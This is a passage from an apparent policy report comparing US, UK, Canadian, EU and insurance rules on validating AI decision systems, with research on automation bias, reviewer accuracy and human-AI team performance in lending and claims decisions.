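The UK equivalent is *SS1/23* (2023), from the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), the part of the Bank of England that supervises banks. It took effect in May 2024 and applies to firms with permission to calculate their capital requirements using their own models. An amendment in April 2026 only gave firms that newly receive this permission 12 months to comply. In Canada, a new version of *Guideline E-23*, from the bank and insurance supervisor OSFI, is broader and takes effect on 1 May 2027. The current version covers only deposit-taking institutions, according to Mondaq's *OSFI Quarterly Release*,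 and the new one adds insurers.

All three texts describe roughly the same process. Take the lender whose AI system scores loan applications.

The lender first enters the system in an inventory. OSFI wants the entry to include the model's owner, version, data sources, approved uses, known limitations and next review date. In *Model risk management principles for banks*, the PRA also asks firms to compare a model's intended use with its actual use. That comparison would show, for example, whether staff had begun using a model built for salaried applicants on self-employed ones.

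Next, the lender ranks the model. US regulators judge its "materiality" by how much business depends on it and what the business uses it for. They consider this alongside the model's inherent risk, which grows with complexity and the number of assumptions. The PRA asks for a rating of materiality and complexity. It treats a model as more complex if its data are poor or unstructured, or if people can't easily predict what it will do.

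These rankings mostly measure danger to the bank. US regulators define model risk as the potential for adverse financial consequences, and the PRA tells firms to consider the effect on their solvency, although it also counts the number of customers affected. OSFI includes customer impact among its factors. A model that decides 2,000 small hardship loans a year could easily end up in a low tier because its failure would barely affect the bank, even though an applicant who is wrongly refused could lose her home.

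Independent validators then examine whether the design makes sense and whether the data represent the people the model will score. They test the model on applications from a later period than the one the developers used, and compare it with a simpler model. The PRA also wants someone to verify that the live system does the calculations as intended. The model's rank determines how much of this work the lender does.

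Under the PRA's scheme, the validators make a recommendation, and a separate person or committee then decides whether to approve the model for use. OSFI expects more senior people to approve riskier models. It allows a model with known weaknesses if the institution has measures in place to mitigate them. US regulators accept that an urgent business need may justify using a model before validation is complete, with limits on its use or closer monitoring.

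A lender could offer human review as the safeguard against a known flaw in an AI system. If nobody has measured what share of errors the reviewers catch, the lender would be accepting the flaw without knowing how well the safeguard works.

Once the model is in use, the lender monitors it against thresholds set in advance. Loan officers' overrides also provide evidence about the model. The PRA includes analysis of overrides among its monitoring tests, and OSFI gives excessive overrides as a possible reason to retire a model. This is a sensible use of overrides, as long as the lender checks whether they were correct. Otherwise, it could retire a good model because of mistaken overrides.

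In lending, monitoring detects wrong approvals far better than wrong refusals. The standard test, which US regulators call outcomes analysis, compares predictions with what later happened, but refused applicants leave no repayment record. A lender could learn more by approving a small random sample of applicants just below the threshold and tracking who repays. None of the three texts specifically calls for this, and the lender would have to accept some extra defaults.

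The last step is to repeat the validation periodically. The PRA expects these repeats to be less detailed than the first validation, at intervals that depend on the model's tier. SR 11-7 called on banks to review each model at least once a year, but SR 26-2 sets no interval.

### Who may validate a model

The supervisors ask for more than technical skill from validators. A validator who understands the mathematics but fears the head of lending may find the flaw in the treatment of seasonal income and report it as a minor limitation.

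| | US (SR 26-2) | UK (SS1/23) | Canada (E-23) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competence | Technical knowledge, modelling expertise and the ability to challenge critically | Technical expertise and enough familiarity with the business line | Requisite skills and experience, particularly for AI |
| Independence | Enough to stay objective, with no prescribed structure | Separate from developers and owners, with separate reporting lines | Separate from development; outside reviewers allowed |
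| Authority | Standing and influence to bring about changes | Standing to challenge, with access to the board or its committees | Senior management must define roles and resource them properly |

The US text has moved furthest from formal independence. Under SR 11-7, validators were generally supposed to be people who hadn't developed the model, didn't use it and had no stake in the result. US regulators now say that the quality of validation depends on how rigorous the review is, not on how the bank organises its risk function. They have a point, since a separate department can be useless. But an examiner will find it much harder to judge rigour than to check who reports to whom.

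None of the supervisors requires a licence. The PRA comes closest to checking the validators themselves, because it wants firms to monitor how effective their validation is and internal auditors to verify the validators' experience and incentives. But none of the three asks firms to plant a known flaw in a model and see whether the validators find it, which would be the equivalent of a seeded error. Their texts also give no figures on how many flaws validation catches. On this point, the case for checking the system is no better supported than the case for approving each output.

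### The gap around generative AI

SR 26-2 excludes generative AI and AI agents because they are "novel and rapidly evolving". It covers a conventional machine-learning credit score, but not an AI assistant that reads the application and writes a recommendation to refuse it. Regulators expect banks to use their general risk management practices to choose suitable controls for excluded systems. Michelle Bowman, the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, told a roundtable in May that she expects those practices to support the adoption of generative AI, according to Law360's *OCC Says AI Presents A Double-Edged Sword To Banks*.

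Banks may not wait for more specific guidance. In its spring 2026 report, the OCC said banks might consider expanding their use of generative AI and agents for "material financial decisions", according to Goodwin's *OCC Report Signals AI Governance Guidance Is on the Horizon* (2026). The OCC also warned that industry methods for validating such systems are still evolving. In April the regulators promised a request for information on banks' use of AI, a step before guidance.

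The UK and Canadian texts contain no such exclusion. The PRA's definition of a model includes qualitative outputs, so a drafted recommendation could count as a model output, and its principles apply regardless of technology. The Canadian definition covers AI and machine learning methods.

Generative AI is hard to validate even when it is in scope. A bank that rents a language model can't inspect how the developer trained it, and the developer may replace it every few months. OSFI tells institutions to track version updates from outside suppliers. If each update requires a fresh validation, a bank could spend much of the year using a model that nobody has finished testing. Output review at least applies to whichever version is running.

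### Insurers and systems that only advise

US states regulate insurance, and their regulators write common texts through the National Association of Insurance Commissioners (NAIC). The NAIC's *Use of Artificial Intelligence Systems by Insurers* (2023) is a model bulletin that each state can issue under its own name. Under the bulletin, every insurer should keep a written programme for AI systems that "make, or support" regulated decisions, including underwriting, claims and fraud detection. Senior managers should answer to the board for the programme.

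Under the bulletin's principle of proportionality, the controls should match the insurer's own assessment of the risk to consumers. NAIC gives five factors for that assessment:

- the nature of the decisions
- the type and degree of potential harm to consumers
- how far humans are involved in the final decision
- how well the insurer can explain the outcome to the consumer
- how much the insurer relies on outside data and models

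This ranking starts from the policyholder's loss, unlike the bank rankings. A claims system that handles few but large claims should therefore rank high even if the insurer could easily absorb its mistakes. But the insurer does the ranking itself and benefits from a low rank, which means less work.

Insurers and regulators disagree about systems that only advise a person. The NAIC's *Big Data and Artificial Intelligence (H) Working Group* (2026) records their debate in December 2025, when the working group edited a questionnaire for examiners that several states were about to pilot. Karin Gyger, of the life insurers' association ACLI, proposed leaving out algorithms that don't make autonomous decisions from the questionnaire. The regulators refused because such systems still influence decisions. David Snyder, of the property insurers' association APCIA, wanted to concentrate on potentially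 high-risk systems, including those that act without human involvement.

The insurers' position has some merit. Almost any software in a claims department influences decisions, and an examiner who receives a list of 400 tools may overlook the four that matter. The handler's decision is also already subject to claims law, whatever software she used. But the proposal would have left out the system that recommends denying the water damage claim, because a handler confirms each denial. If she confirms nearly all of them without much thought, the denials are in effect automated, and examiners would not ask about the system.

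Under the working group's broad test for the inventory part of the questionnaire, a model has direct consumer impact if it helps to "augment or automate" decisions about consumers. The group rejected APCIA's request to limit the inventory to high-risk uses, because the inventory is meant to show regulators what AI systems insurers have. An examiner who sees only the systems an insurer calls high-risk can't tell which others it should have ranked as high-risk.

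The more detailed part of the questionnaire still relies on the insurer's own view of which systems are high-risk, though regulators can ask how the insurer reached that view.

### What the EU counts as high-risk

The EU AI Act places a system in its high-risk tier if its use is listed in Annex III. Two of the listed uses concern finance. One is evaluating an individual's creditworthiness or setting their credit score, except to detect financial fraud. The other is assessing risk and setting prices for individuals in life and health insurance. The provider, meaning the company that develops the system or has it developed, must manage the system's risks, govern its data, document it and make it suitably accurate.

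Both entries cover less than their wording suggests. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems*, published in May 2026, give examples.

| System | High-risk under the draft? |
|---|---|
| Credit score for a mortgage or consumer loan | Yes |
| Credit score used only for travel loans or margin trading | No |
| Separate system that only sets the loan's interest rate | No |
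| One system that assesses creditworthiness and sets the rate | Yes |
| Assessing or pricing a life or health insurance applicant | Yes |
| Pricing home or car insurance | No |
| Deciding a health insurance claim | No |
| Assessing whether an investment product suits a customer | No |

Of this report's three cases, only the loan is high-risk in the EU. The bond fund recommendation and the water damage claim are not, although Anthropic's terms require a qualified reviewer for each. Perhaps most surprisingly, several US states apply their strictest AI rules to refusals of medical care, while the Commission would leave an ordinary health insurer's claims system out of the high-risk class because it neither assesses an applicant nor sets a premium.

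The Act combines checks on the system with human oversight. Under Article 14, the provider must design a high-risk system so that the people overseeing it can understand its limits, interpret its output, override it and stop it. The provider must also enable them to "remain aware" of automation bias. Article 26 requires the deployer, the firm that uses the system, to give oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to support them in the work.

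Neither article sets a minimum detection rate or defines competence. An overseer trained on automation bias may be aware of it and still agree with every score. Article 14 also does not require a person to approve each credit decision. It requires people to confirm individual results only for remote biometric identification, where two must do so. A lender could probably comply by having an overseer monitor the system and step in when something looks wrong, although the GDPR's limits on solely automated decisions would still apply.

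Lenders don't have to comply with these duties yet. The duties were due to apply from August 2026, but William Fry's *EU Publishes Draft Guidelines on Classification of High-Risk AI Systems* (2026) explains that Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, known as the AI Omnibus, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the Annex III uses. Systems already in use by then stay exempt until their design changes significantly, which gives a lender a reason to launch a new scoring model in November 2027 and then avoid major improvements.

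The Commission's guidelines are also still in draft. Consultation closed on 23 July, and the Commission was expected to adopt the final version by the end of 2026, according to Secure Privacy's *EU AI Act High-Risk Classification 2026* (2026). Even then, it won't be binding. Only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, as Addleshaw Goddard's *EU AI Act draft Commission guidelines classification high risk AI systems* points out, but national authorities will probably follow the Commission.

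### Does adding a reviewer lower the tier?

Under the Commission's draft, a provider cannot take a credit-scoring system out of the high-risk class by promising that a loan officer will confirm every refusal. The class depends on the system's intended purpose, which is the same whether or not an officer reads the score.

The structure of the Act supports this answer, because the Act regulates the quality of oversight only for high-risk systems. If having a reviewer were enough to take a system out of that class, the rules on the reviewer's competence and authority would no longer apply, and a provider could use a reviewer who lacked both.

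Human involvement can still matter indirectly. Article 6(3) of the Act exempts a listed system that performs a narrow procedural task, prepares for an assessment, improves work that a person has already completed, or detects deviations from past decisions without replacing the human assessment. A tool that improves the wording of an officer's finished decision may qualify, but a tool that recommends a decision for the officer to confirm doesn't, because the Commission considers a specific recommendation too influential to be preparatory. Providers can't qualify by splitting one system into several harmless-looking parts, since the Commission would assess the parts together.

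Credit scoring systems almost never qualify for the exemption, because it excludes systems that profile people. Profiling includes using personal data to evaluate someone's economic situation.

The NAIC bulletin is less strict. It counts human involvement as one factor in choosing controls but does not specify how much weight to give it, or whether it calls for stricter or lighter controls. Most insurers would presumably read this as permission to use lighter controls where a person makes the final decision. Suppose thorough validation could cut a claims system's error rate to 2%, but the insurer settles for 4% because handlers will review the outputs. With the reviewers from the first section's example, 352 of 10,000 decisions would be wrong, compared with 200 under thorough validation and no review.

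The Commission's approach also has a drawback, because it gives lenders no regulatory credit for better human review. If a lender builds a review process that catches 95% of errors and rarely spoils a correct decision, its customers face less risk, but its system stays in the same class as one with a careless reviewer. A supervisor could base credit on measured rates of error detection and wrongful override instead of on the presence of a reviewer. This would suit bank and insurance supervisors better than the EU Act, which requires a provider to classify its system before putting it into use, when there is nothing to measure yet.

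### When errors sit in the wrong tier

Concentrating effort on the riskiest decisions works only if that is where the errors are. Suppose a lender's system makes 100 errors, 25 in a tier where nobody reviews the outputs and 75 in a tier where reviewers catch 60% of errors. The reviewers catch 45 and miss 30. With the 25 that nobody reviewed, 55 errors remain.

The lender has therefore caught only 45% of the errors. In general, if a share *m* of the errors sits in the unreviewed tier and reviewers detect a share *d* of the rest, the lender catches (1 − *m*)*d* of all errors. Even perfect reviewers would miss the 25 errors in the unreviewed tier. Raising the detection rate from 60% to 80% would catch 15 more errors, and so would moving those 25 into the reviewed tier with detection still at 60%.

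The lender should not review everything, because reviewers also introduce errors. If the unreviewed tier contains 8,000 decisions and reviewers wrongly override 2% of the correct ones, reviewing the whole tier would correct 15 of the 25 errors but introduce about 160. The lender needs to find the part of the tier that it ranked wrongly. If all 25 errors came from 250 loans to seasonal workers, reviewing only those loans would correct 15 errors and introduce about five. Fixing how the model treats seasonal income would be better still.

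A model can end up in the wrong tier because a bank ranked it by the size of the portfolio and ignored how a refusal affects the applicant. Staff may also start using a tool for something more serious than its owner intended, such as relying on its summary of a plumber's report to decide a claim. The PRA asks firms to have each model's tier independently reassessed during validation and revalidation, and to check the ranking method itself periodically. OSFI wants institutions to revisit a rating when a model's use, data or performance changes.

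For individual decisions, the lender can sample the unreviewed tier, but if it checks 400 of the 8,000 decisions at random, there is a 28% chance that it finds none of the 25 errors. If the tier contains eight types of loan, one of which is loans to seasonal workers, the lender can check 50 of each type. The work is the same, but the chance of missing the problem with seasonal workers falls below 1%. If the lender has instead grouped its loans by size or branch, the errors may again be spread too thinly to notice.

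## The view that human review gives false assurance or makes decisions worse

Some critics don't consider a human reviewer a safeguard, unlike AI developers who want a person to approve each output and supervisors who want firms to test the model. The legal and policy scholar Ben Green argues that rules requiring review make flawed systems look safe and shift the blame when those systems fail. Psychologists who compare experts with statistical formulas warn that a reviewer who is less accurate than the system may make its decisions worse by overriding them.

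Human review at a firm can give false assurance without making decisions worse, or the reverse. A claims handler who agrees with every recommendation introduces no errors, but her name on the file suggests a check that never happened. A handler who often overrides the system's recommendations is reviewing them, but she may do more harm than the one who always agrees.

### Green's case against oversight rules

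*The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2021) surveys 41 laws, bills and guidance documents. Twenty restrict decisions made "solely" by machine, as Article 22 of the GDPR does. Another 14 stress the discretion of the official who decides, and seven provide for "meaningful" human involvement.

Green argues that none of this wording protects people. An agency can get round a ban on solely automated decisions by adding a token reviewer. Discretion helps only if officials override the system in the right cases, but judges in several parts of the US have frequently detained defendants despite recommendations, based on risk scores, to release them. Meaningful oversight is supposed to include understanding the system, but in some experiments explanations made people trust wrong recommendations more.

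The argument behind this evidence is that an agency adopts an algorithm because it predicts better than the staff do, then asks the same staff to check it. Green thinks that judging a prediction is harder than making one. That seems right for a credit score, since a loan officer has no obvious way to tell that a 3% risk of default should have been 2%. It is less convincing for a drafted denial that cites a clause in the policy, because the handler can read the clause.

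Green's evidence is also from 2021 or earlier, and much of it concerns risk scores and facial recognition. Green acknowledges contrary evidence from an evaluation in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where child welfare staff overrode many of an algorithm's errors.

The argument about false security depends on the evidence that oversight fails. In 2016 the Wisconsin Supreme Court let judges consult COMPAS, a score that predicts reoffending, provided they kept their discretion. It upheld one man's sentence because the trial judge would have imposed the same one without the score. Green points out that a score is useful only if it changes some sentences, in which case it needs to be good enough to justify changing them. The court avoided deciding whether COMPAS was good enough by pointing to the judge's discretion. A lender similarly avoids deciding whether a poorly tested model is good enough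 when it relies on its loan officers to make up for the model's flaws.

Green doesn't want to remove people and let algorithms decide alone. The proposal is for "institutional oversight", in which an agency must justify an algorithm before using it:

- It first asks whether the use is acceptable at all. Green would ban police facial recognition however accurate it became.
- It then considers how much individual discretion the decision needs and how far tests support the algorithm. If the decision needs little discretion and the algorithm is trustworthy, the algorithm can mostly decide alone. If the decision needs a lot of discretion and the algorithm is untrustworthy, people should decide without it.
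- In the cases between, the agency has to show by experiment that people using the algorithm decide better than people without it. Green suggests starting with laypeople, who are cheap to recruit, and then testing the staff who will do the work.
- The agency publishes its case, and the public or an elected body approves or rejects it. Monitoring continues after approval.

Most of this resembles feature approval. Green's important addition is to test the model and its reviewers together, while bank supervisors ask for tests of the model alone. A bank could adopt joint testing now. Public approval is harder to transfer to a private insurer, where the nearest equivalent is probably a regulator's consent.

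### Who takes the blame

Green also objects that human review shifts blame onto the people who use a system and away from those who sold it or chose to buy it. After a facial recognition match led Detroit police to arrest the wrong man, the technology companies and the police chief all blamed the officers who had used the system, though the chief had acknowledged that it was wrong 96% of the time. The officers investigated badly, but they hadn't chosen to buy the system.

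*Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) describes cases in which a person with limited control over an automated system takes the blame for its failure. This protects the technology's reputation, just as a car's crumple zone protects the driver by absorbing the force of a crash.

One of Elish's cases is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. A valve had jammed open, and the control room had no gauge that directly measured the cooling water around the core. Acting on wrong information, operators shut off pumps that would have cooled the reactor, and headlines blamed human error. Another case is the Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018. The car's software had misidentified her, and Uber had disabled the emergency braking that Volvo built into the car. Attention soon turned to the safety driver, who had been looking down. Her job was to watch a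 system that usually worked and take over within seconds when it didn't, which people do poorly.

A claims handler can end up in a similar position. Suppose management gives her six minutes per file and an AI summary that leaves out the burst pipe. She denies the claim, the policyholder complains, and the log contains her name and the word "approved", but not the staffing decision that made a careful check impossible. Reviewers' time seems to matter, judging by a study of patent examiners that Naito cites. When promotion cut their hours per application, examiners searched less and granted more patents, of lower average validity.

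Elish doesn't claim that every automated system has a crumple zone. When the Therac-25 radiotherapy machine gave patients massive overdoses in the 1980s, investigators traced the fault to its software, and the technicians largely escaped blame because the machine had indicated that no dose was delivered. The people most exposed to blame are those who appear to have been able to step in. A rule that lets a reviewer change the output makes real review possible, but it also makes her easier to blame if she lacks enough time or information.

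### A duty that is hard to enforce

Laux and Ruschemeier doubt that a regulator could enforce the EU AI Act's duty to help overseers stay aware of automation bias.

The EU AI Act mentions automation bias only in the obligations of the provider, the company that builds the system, but the company that uses the system controls many of the causes. The provider controls the screen and the instructions, while the lender controls loan officers' workload, training and hours. Laux and Ruschemeier argue that lenders should share the duty to address automation bias, which a plausible reading of the Act would allow.

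Awareness is also hard to prove because it is a state of mind. One bad approval seldom proves automation bias, since careful officers also miss things. Showing a pattern takes many decisions, and reconstructing the work as an experiment afterwards would usually cost too much. Expert witnesses would therefore have to rely on records such as time stamps. They would also need to know which decisions were wrong, and the provider, the lender and a court may disagree about that when the issue is fairness.

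Laux and Ruschemeier fear that providers will do little more than display a warning. A provider could also overcorrect by designing its system to encourage disagreement, which would protect the provider while wrongful overrides harmed the lender and its applicants. Laux and Ruschemeier suggest that the technical standards under the Act should refer to current research on automation bias. Testing each oversight arrangement would give the best evidence, but they expect little support for requiring that everywhere.

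Seeding files with known errors would remove part of this difficulty, because a regulator could then ask for a detection rate without having to establish what reviewers were thinking. A low rate wouldn't by itself prove automation bias, since the reviewers might not know enough to catch the errors. To tell which is the cause, the firm could give the same files to reviewers who don't see the AI's recommendation. If they catch many more of the errors, seeing the recommendation is probably making the others miss them.

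### What accountability is worth without accuracy

Defenders of review can accept much of this and still want a person involved. Elish agrees that it is reasonable to hold people accountable, because a machine can't answer to society in the same way. A rejected applicant may want someone who can explain the decision, listen to new facts and reopen the file, which is worth something even if the lender's overall error rate stays the same.

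Laux and Ruschemeier suggest that EU lawmakers may have made a similar choice. The Act warns overseers against following a system too readily but not against rejecting it too readily. This makes sense if the aim is to keep decisions in human hands and accept some human mistakes, including wrongful overrides. However, applicants, who are not consulted, often bear the harm from those overrides.

Blame-shifting is also less of a problem in finance than in Green's police example, at least legally, because the brokerage or insurer normally remains liable to the customer. It is still a danger inside the firm, where a manager who chose a bad system can discipline the handler who failed to correct it.

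Accountability is valuable, but it does not require someone to read every file. A lender could instead make the executive who approved the model answerable for its errors and employ skilled people to hear appeals.

### Formulas against experts

Paul Meehl's broken-leg example is a standard argument for letting people overrule a formula, but he also collected evidence against doing so. In 1954 he reviewed about 20 studies that compared professionals' predictions with those of a statistical rule. The rule did at least as well as the professionals in every study, according to *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures* (Grove and Meehl, 1996).

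A 1943 study, for example, compared counsellors with a formula at predicting the grades of new college students. The formula used only an aptitude score and the student's school record. The counsellors had both of these, plus further tests, an eight-page form and an interview. They predicted women's grades about as well as the formula did, and men's grades less accurately.

Grove and Meehl examined 136 studies, mostly about health and human behaviour, but also about outcomes such as bankruptcy of firms. Formulas were clearly more accurate than experts in 64 studies and clearly less accurate in eight, with little difference in the other 64. They counted a difference as clear if it was at least as large as that between 50% and 60% correct. *Clinical versus mechanical prediction*, by Grove, Zald and colleagues, estimated that formulas were about 10% more accurate on average.

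Grove and Meehl argue that a firm can't avoid choosing between a formula and human judgment by using both. If an applicant to a college qualifies under the formula but the committee wants to reject her, the college can't follow both. Output review gives the reviewer the final say in such conflicts, although on this evidence the formula should usually prevail.

But these studies don't show that overrides add errors. They mainly compared an expert's own prediction with a formula's, whereas a reviewer starts from the system's answers and can leave most of them unchanged. In a yes-or-no decision, each override either corrects an error or creates one, so overrides reduce the number of errors only if more than half of them are right. In the first section's example, 240 of the 432 overrides (56%) were right when the AI's error rate was 4%, but only 60 of 258 (23%) were right when it was 1%.

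A reviewer who predicts worse than the model overall can therefore still improve on it if she overrides only decisions that are probably wrong. Suppose a loan officer changes 50 of 10,000 decisions and is right about 40 of them. She corrects 40 errors and introduces 10, so there are 30 fewer errors. Meehl's evidence doesn't rule out such selective review, though it is a reason to doubt that most reviewers manage it.

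### How much underwriters disagree

The decision may also depend on which reviewer gets the file. Daniel Kahneman, Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein call this unwanted variation noise, and their best-known example comes from insurance. In 2015, Kahneman gave a set of cases to 48 underwriters at a large insurer, according to Insurance Thought Leadership's *Our big problem noise*. The measure of noise, as Kahneman describes it in Conversable Economist's *Bias has been overestimated at the expense of noise* (2019), is the difference between two randomly chosen underwriters' premiums, divided by the average of the two premiums.

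*How noisy is your company?* (strategy+business, 2021) reports findings from a book by three authors. The median difference between underwriters pricing the same policy was 55%, whereas executives had expected about 10%. At 55%, one underwriter might charge £1,450 and a colleague £2,550. For claims adjusters who valued identical claims, the median difference was 43%. An interview with Kahneman and Sibony in McKinsey Quarterly gives a similar figure, 44%, for analysts at an investment firm.

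If reviewers differ this much, some overrides will reflect which reviewer got the file rather than an error in the output. The variation also makes reviewers' accuracy harder to measure. A second expert can say whether a policy covers a leak, but if adjusters typically differ by 43% on the value of a claim, one expert's figure is a poor standard for judging another's.

The study is limited as evidence about review because the underwriters set prices themselves instead of checking a machine's price. Checking one would probably have pulled their figures closer together, whether or not the machine was right. A model can also be consistent but inaccurate, for example by overcharging every seasonal worker by the same 20%. And a language model may give different answers when given the same file twice, so replacing people with one doesn't necessarily remove the noise.

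### Combinations of people and AI

The most direct evidence comes from experiments that measured people alone, an AI system alone and the two together. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 106 such experiments from 74 papers published between January 2020 and June 2023. It expressed each of 370 comparisons from these experiments as Hedges' *g*, the difference between two average scores divided by the standard deviation. People made the final decision in more than 95% of the systems, so most of the experiments resemble output review.

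| Comparison | *g* | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Combination against people alone | 0.64 | 0.53 to 0.74 |
| Combination against the better of people or AI alone | −0.23 | −0.39 to −0.07 |
| Same, decision tasks | −0.27 | −0.44 to −0.10 |
| Same, creation tasks | 0.19 | −0.09 to 0.48 |
| Same, where people were better alone | 0.46 | 0.28 to 0.66 |
| Same, where AI was better alone | −0.54 | −0.71 to −0.37 |

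AI therefore helped people, but on average the stronger of the two would have done better alone. The losses came in decision tasks, where people chose among fixed options, as a loan officer does. In creation tasks, such as writing text or making images, the combinations did somewhat better than either alone, though the gain could be due to chance. An adviser's editing of a drafted proposal is closer to a creation task, so these results are a little more encouraging for advisers than for loan officers.

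In one experiment, people working with an AI did worse than the AI alone when the AI was better at the task, but did better than either alone when people were better at it. In spotting fake hotel reviews, people were right 55% of the time, the AI 73%, and people with the AI's advice 69%. In identifying birds, people alone were right 81% of the time, the AI 73%, and the two together 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at knowing when to trust the AI.

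All of these experiments predate mid-2023, and most of the systems were not generative. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) used AI agents to gather 420 newer papers on generative AI, with 1,955 comparisons, and found much the same. People working with AI did better than people alone (*g* = 0.53) but worse than either the person or the AI alone, whichever was better (*g* = −0.35). The second figure comes from only 54 experiments, because few researchers tested the AI by itself, and it shrinks to −0.20 without the outliers. The AI alone did much better than people on decision tasks and about as well as them on creation tasks.

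If AI's lead over people in making decisions keeps growing, more reviewers will be in the same position as the people who judged hotel reviews. The newer analysis covers only peer-reviewed studies, so many of its experiments presumably used weaker models than firms have now.

### What the averages leave out

The results varied widely around these averages, and some combinations outperformed both people alone and AI alone. Supporters of human review can reasonably argue that firms should look for the conditions that produce such results. One candidate is giving people and AI separate parts of the task in advance. Only three experiments in the 2024 analysis did this, too few to support a conclusion. In the newer analysis, this arrangement was associated with better results, but Vaccaro and colleagues stress that the link may not be causal.

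Most experiments also score every mistake equally, regardless of how serious it is or whom it harms. "The better of people or AI" is a demanding standard, because a firm often doesn't know in advance which is better, and the law may not let it use the AI alone. For a lender that has to keep its officers, the relevant comparison is between officers with and without the AI, and they usually do better with it.

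The most important thing missing from the experiments may be the reviewer's private knowledge. They don't usually compare the AI with an adviser who spoke to the client yesterday. Grove and Meehl's evidence weakens this objection, since in most of their studies the experts had more information than the formula and were still seldom more accurate. But a specific, decisive fact, such as a client's plan to buy a flat next spring, is different from an interviewer's general impression. Reviewers may correct errors when they act on such facts, even if acting on impressions introduces new ones.

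Grove and Meehl would probably say the adviser should enter the fact into the formula. She could add the flat to the client's file and ask the AI for a new recommendation. The new recommendation would use her knowledge without relying on her judgement about bonds. That works if the system handles the new fact properly, and someone has to check that it does.

### Where the views part

The defenders of individual approval, the supervisors who prefer to test models, and these critics disagree mainly about a few questions that evidence can help answer.

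- What share of wrong outputs do reviewers notice, and does it fall as errors become rarer? If it is close to zero, Green is right about false security, and approval of each output can be defended only on grounds of accountability.
- Are more than half of overrides right? Field studies in lending offer some evidence. If most overrides are wrong, firms should restrict them, unless the errors they repair are much more costly than those they create.
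- Do reviewers who know something the model doesn't make better overrides than those who read the same file? The case for using the client's own adviser depends on this.
- Do a licence, experience or training raise the detection rate? Most approval rules assume that at least one of them does.
- Can a firm change the process so that reviewers catch more errors without spoiling more correct outputs? Green is sceptical but treats this as an open question.
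- Do firms test a model less carefully when they know that a person will check its outputs? If so, a reviewer who catches some errors could still leave customers worse off.
- When an error gets through, do investigators look at the staffing and the choice of system, or only at the person who approved the file?

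## Do reviewers notice wrong outputs?

Reviewers catch some wrong outputs but miss many, depending heavily on the kind of error. In the experiments closest to finance, people found roughly 60% to 80% of simple slips, such as a wrong digit or an impossible date. They found fewer than half of the errors that required them to apply a rule or compare two parts of a document. These experiments contained far more errors than a good AI system makes, so the share that reviewers catch in real work could be quite different.

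### From cockpits to hospitals

Psychologists first measured automation bias in flight simulators. In 1999 Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick gave some students an automated aid that announced events during a simulated flight, while others had only the gauges. Students with the aid missed about 41% of the events it failed to announce, compared with 3% for those without it. When the aid gave an instruction that the gauges contradicted, students followed it about 65% of the time. A year later Skitka and colleagues reported that two people working together did no better than one.

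In a 2010 review, Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey attributed such results mainly to attention. People with several tasks look at the raw information less often once a machine seems to be monitoring it, and this happens to experts as well as novices.

A 2012 review of the medical evidence by Kate Goddard and colleagues found that clinicians gave up a correct judgement for wrong advice in 6% to 11% of cases, according to *Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026). The 2026 paper also cites an estimate that wrong advice makes a wrong clinical judgement 26% more likely, which would raise a 20% error rate to about 25%.

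These figures are smaller than the students' 65%, but most of them can't be compared with it because they are shares of different things. A firm that reads 7% as "reviewers miss 7% of errors" will badly overestimate its reviewers.

### What a 7% bias rate counts

For example, Rosbach and colleagues asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 tissue images. The experts first worked without AI, then repeated the task after a two-week break with an AI system's estimate on the screen. An answer counted as correct if it fell on the right side of 25%, the minimum needed for one method of sequencing tumour DNA.

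In 67 of the 560 assisted assessments, experts moved their answer across the 25% threshold to agree with the AI. They were right to do so in 29 cases and wrong in 38. Rosbach and colleagues divide 38 by 560 to get an automation bias rate of about 7%.

The 560 assessments include all those in which the AI was right and so couldn't have misled anyone. The 38 cases could therefore reflect very different detection rates, depending on how often the AI was wrong. The table shows two hypothetical examples, based on the assumption that experts who were wrong on their own stayed wrong when the AI agreed with them.

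| | AI wrong on 4 of 20 images | AI wrong on 10 of 20 images |
|---|---|---|
| Assessments with wrong advice | 112 | 280 |
| Expert was right when working alone | 80 | 200 |
| Expert then followed the wrong advice | 38 | 38 |
| Expert stayed right | 42 | 162 |
| Overturned, as a share of all 560 | 7% | 7% |
| Overturned, as a share of correct judgements at risk | 48% | 19% |
| Detection rate | 38% | 58% |

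Some of the 38 might also have happened without the AI. An expert who estimates 23% one day may well estimate 27% two weeks later. No group repeated the task without the AI, so there is no measure of how often that happens.

The AI reduced the average error in the experts' estimates from about 14 percentage points to 12. But it moved more answers across the cutoff in the wrong direction (38) than in the right one (29), although that difference could easily be due to chance. Similarly, a loan officer's estimates of default risk could improve on average without leading to better decisions near the approval threshold.

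*Augmentation or erosion?* describes a mammogram experiment by Dratsch and colleagues from which a detection rate is easier to get. Twenty-seven radiologists assigned 50 mammograms to standard risk categories, with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong. Radiologists chose the right category about 80% of the time when the suggestion was right, but only 20% to 46% of the time when it was wrong, depending on their experience. These last figures are detection rates, and they are much worse than the 7% figure suggests.

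Following wrong advice is also different from failing to correct a wrong draft. Suppose three claims handlers approve the wrong denial of the water damage claim. One thought the leak was sudden but changed her mind when she saw the AI's recommendation. Another never opened the plumber's report. The third read it but didn't know how the policy defines a gradual leak. Rosbach and colleagues' measure would count only the first. The policyholder loses the same amount in all three cases, so the detection rate is the right measure of how well review protects the policyholder. But automation bias fully explains only the first handler's mistake, and without it the third handler still wouldn't know the policy's definition.

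### Checking figures from company reports

In the largest recent experiment, reported in *Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025), 2,784 online workers in the US checked greenhouse gas figures against tables from company reports, a task close to a junior analyst's work. For each table, they saw a figure "according to the AI" and judged whether it was correct. The researchers had written these figures themselves, modelling the wrong ones on mistakes that language models had made on similar tables. Each participant saw ten tables, and the researchers scored the last seven, four of which came with a wrong AI figure.

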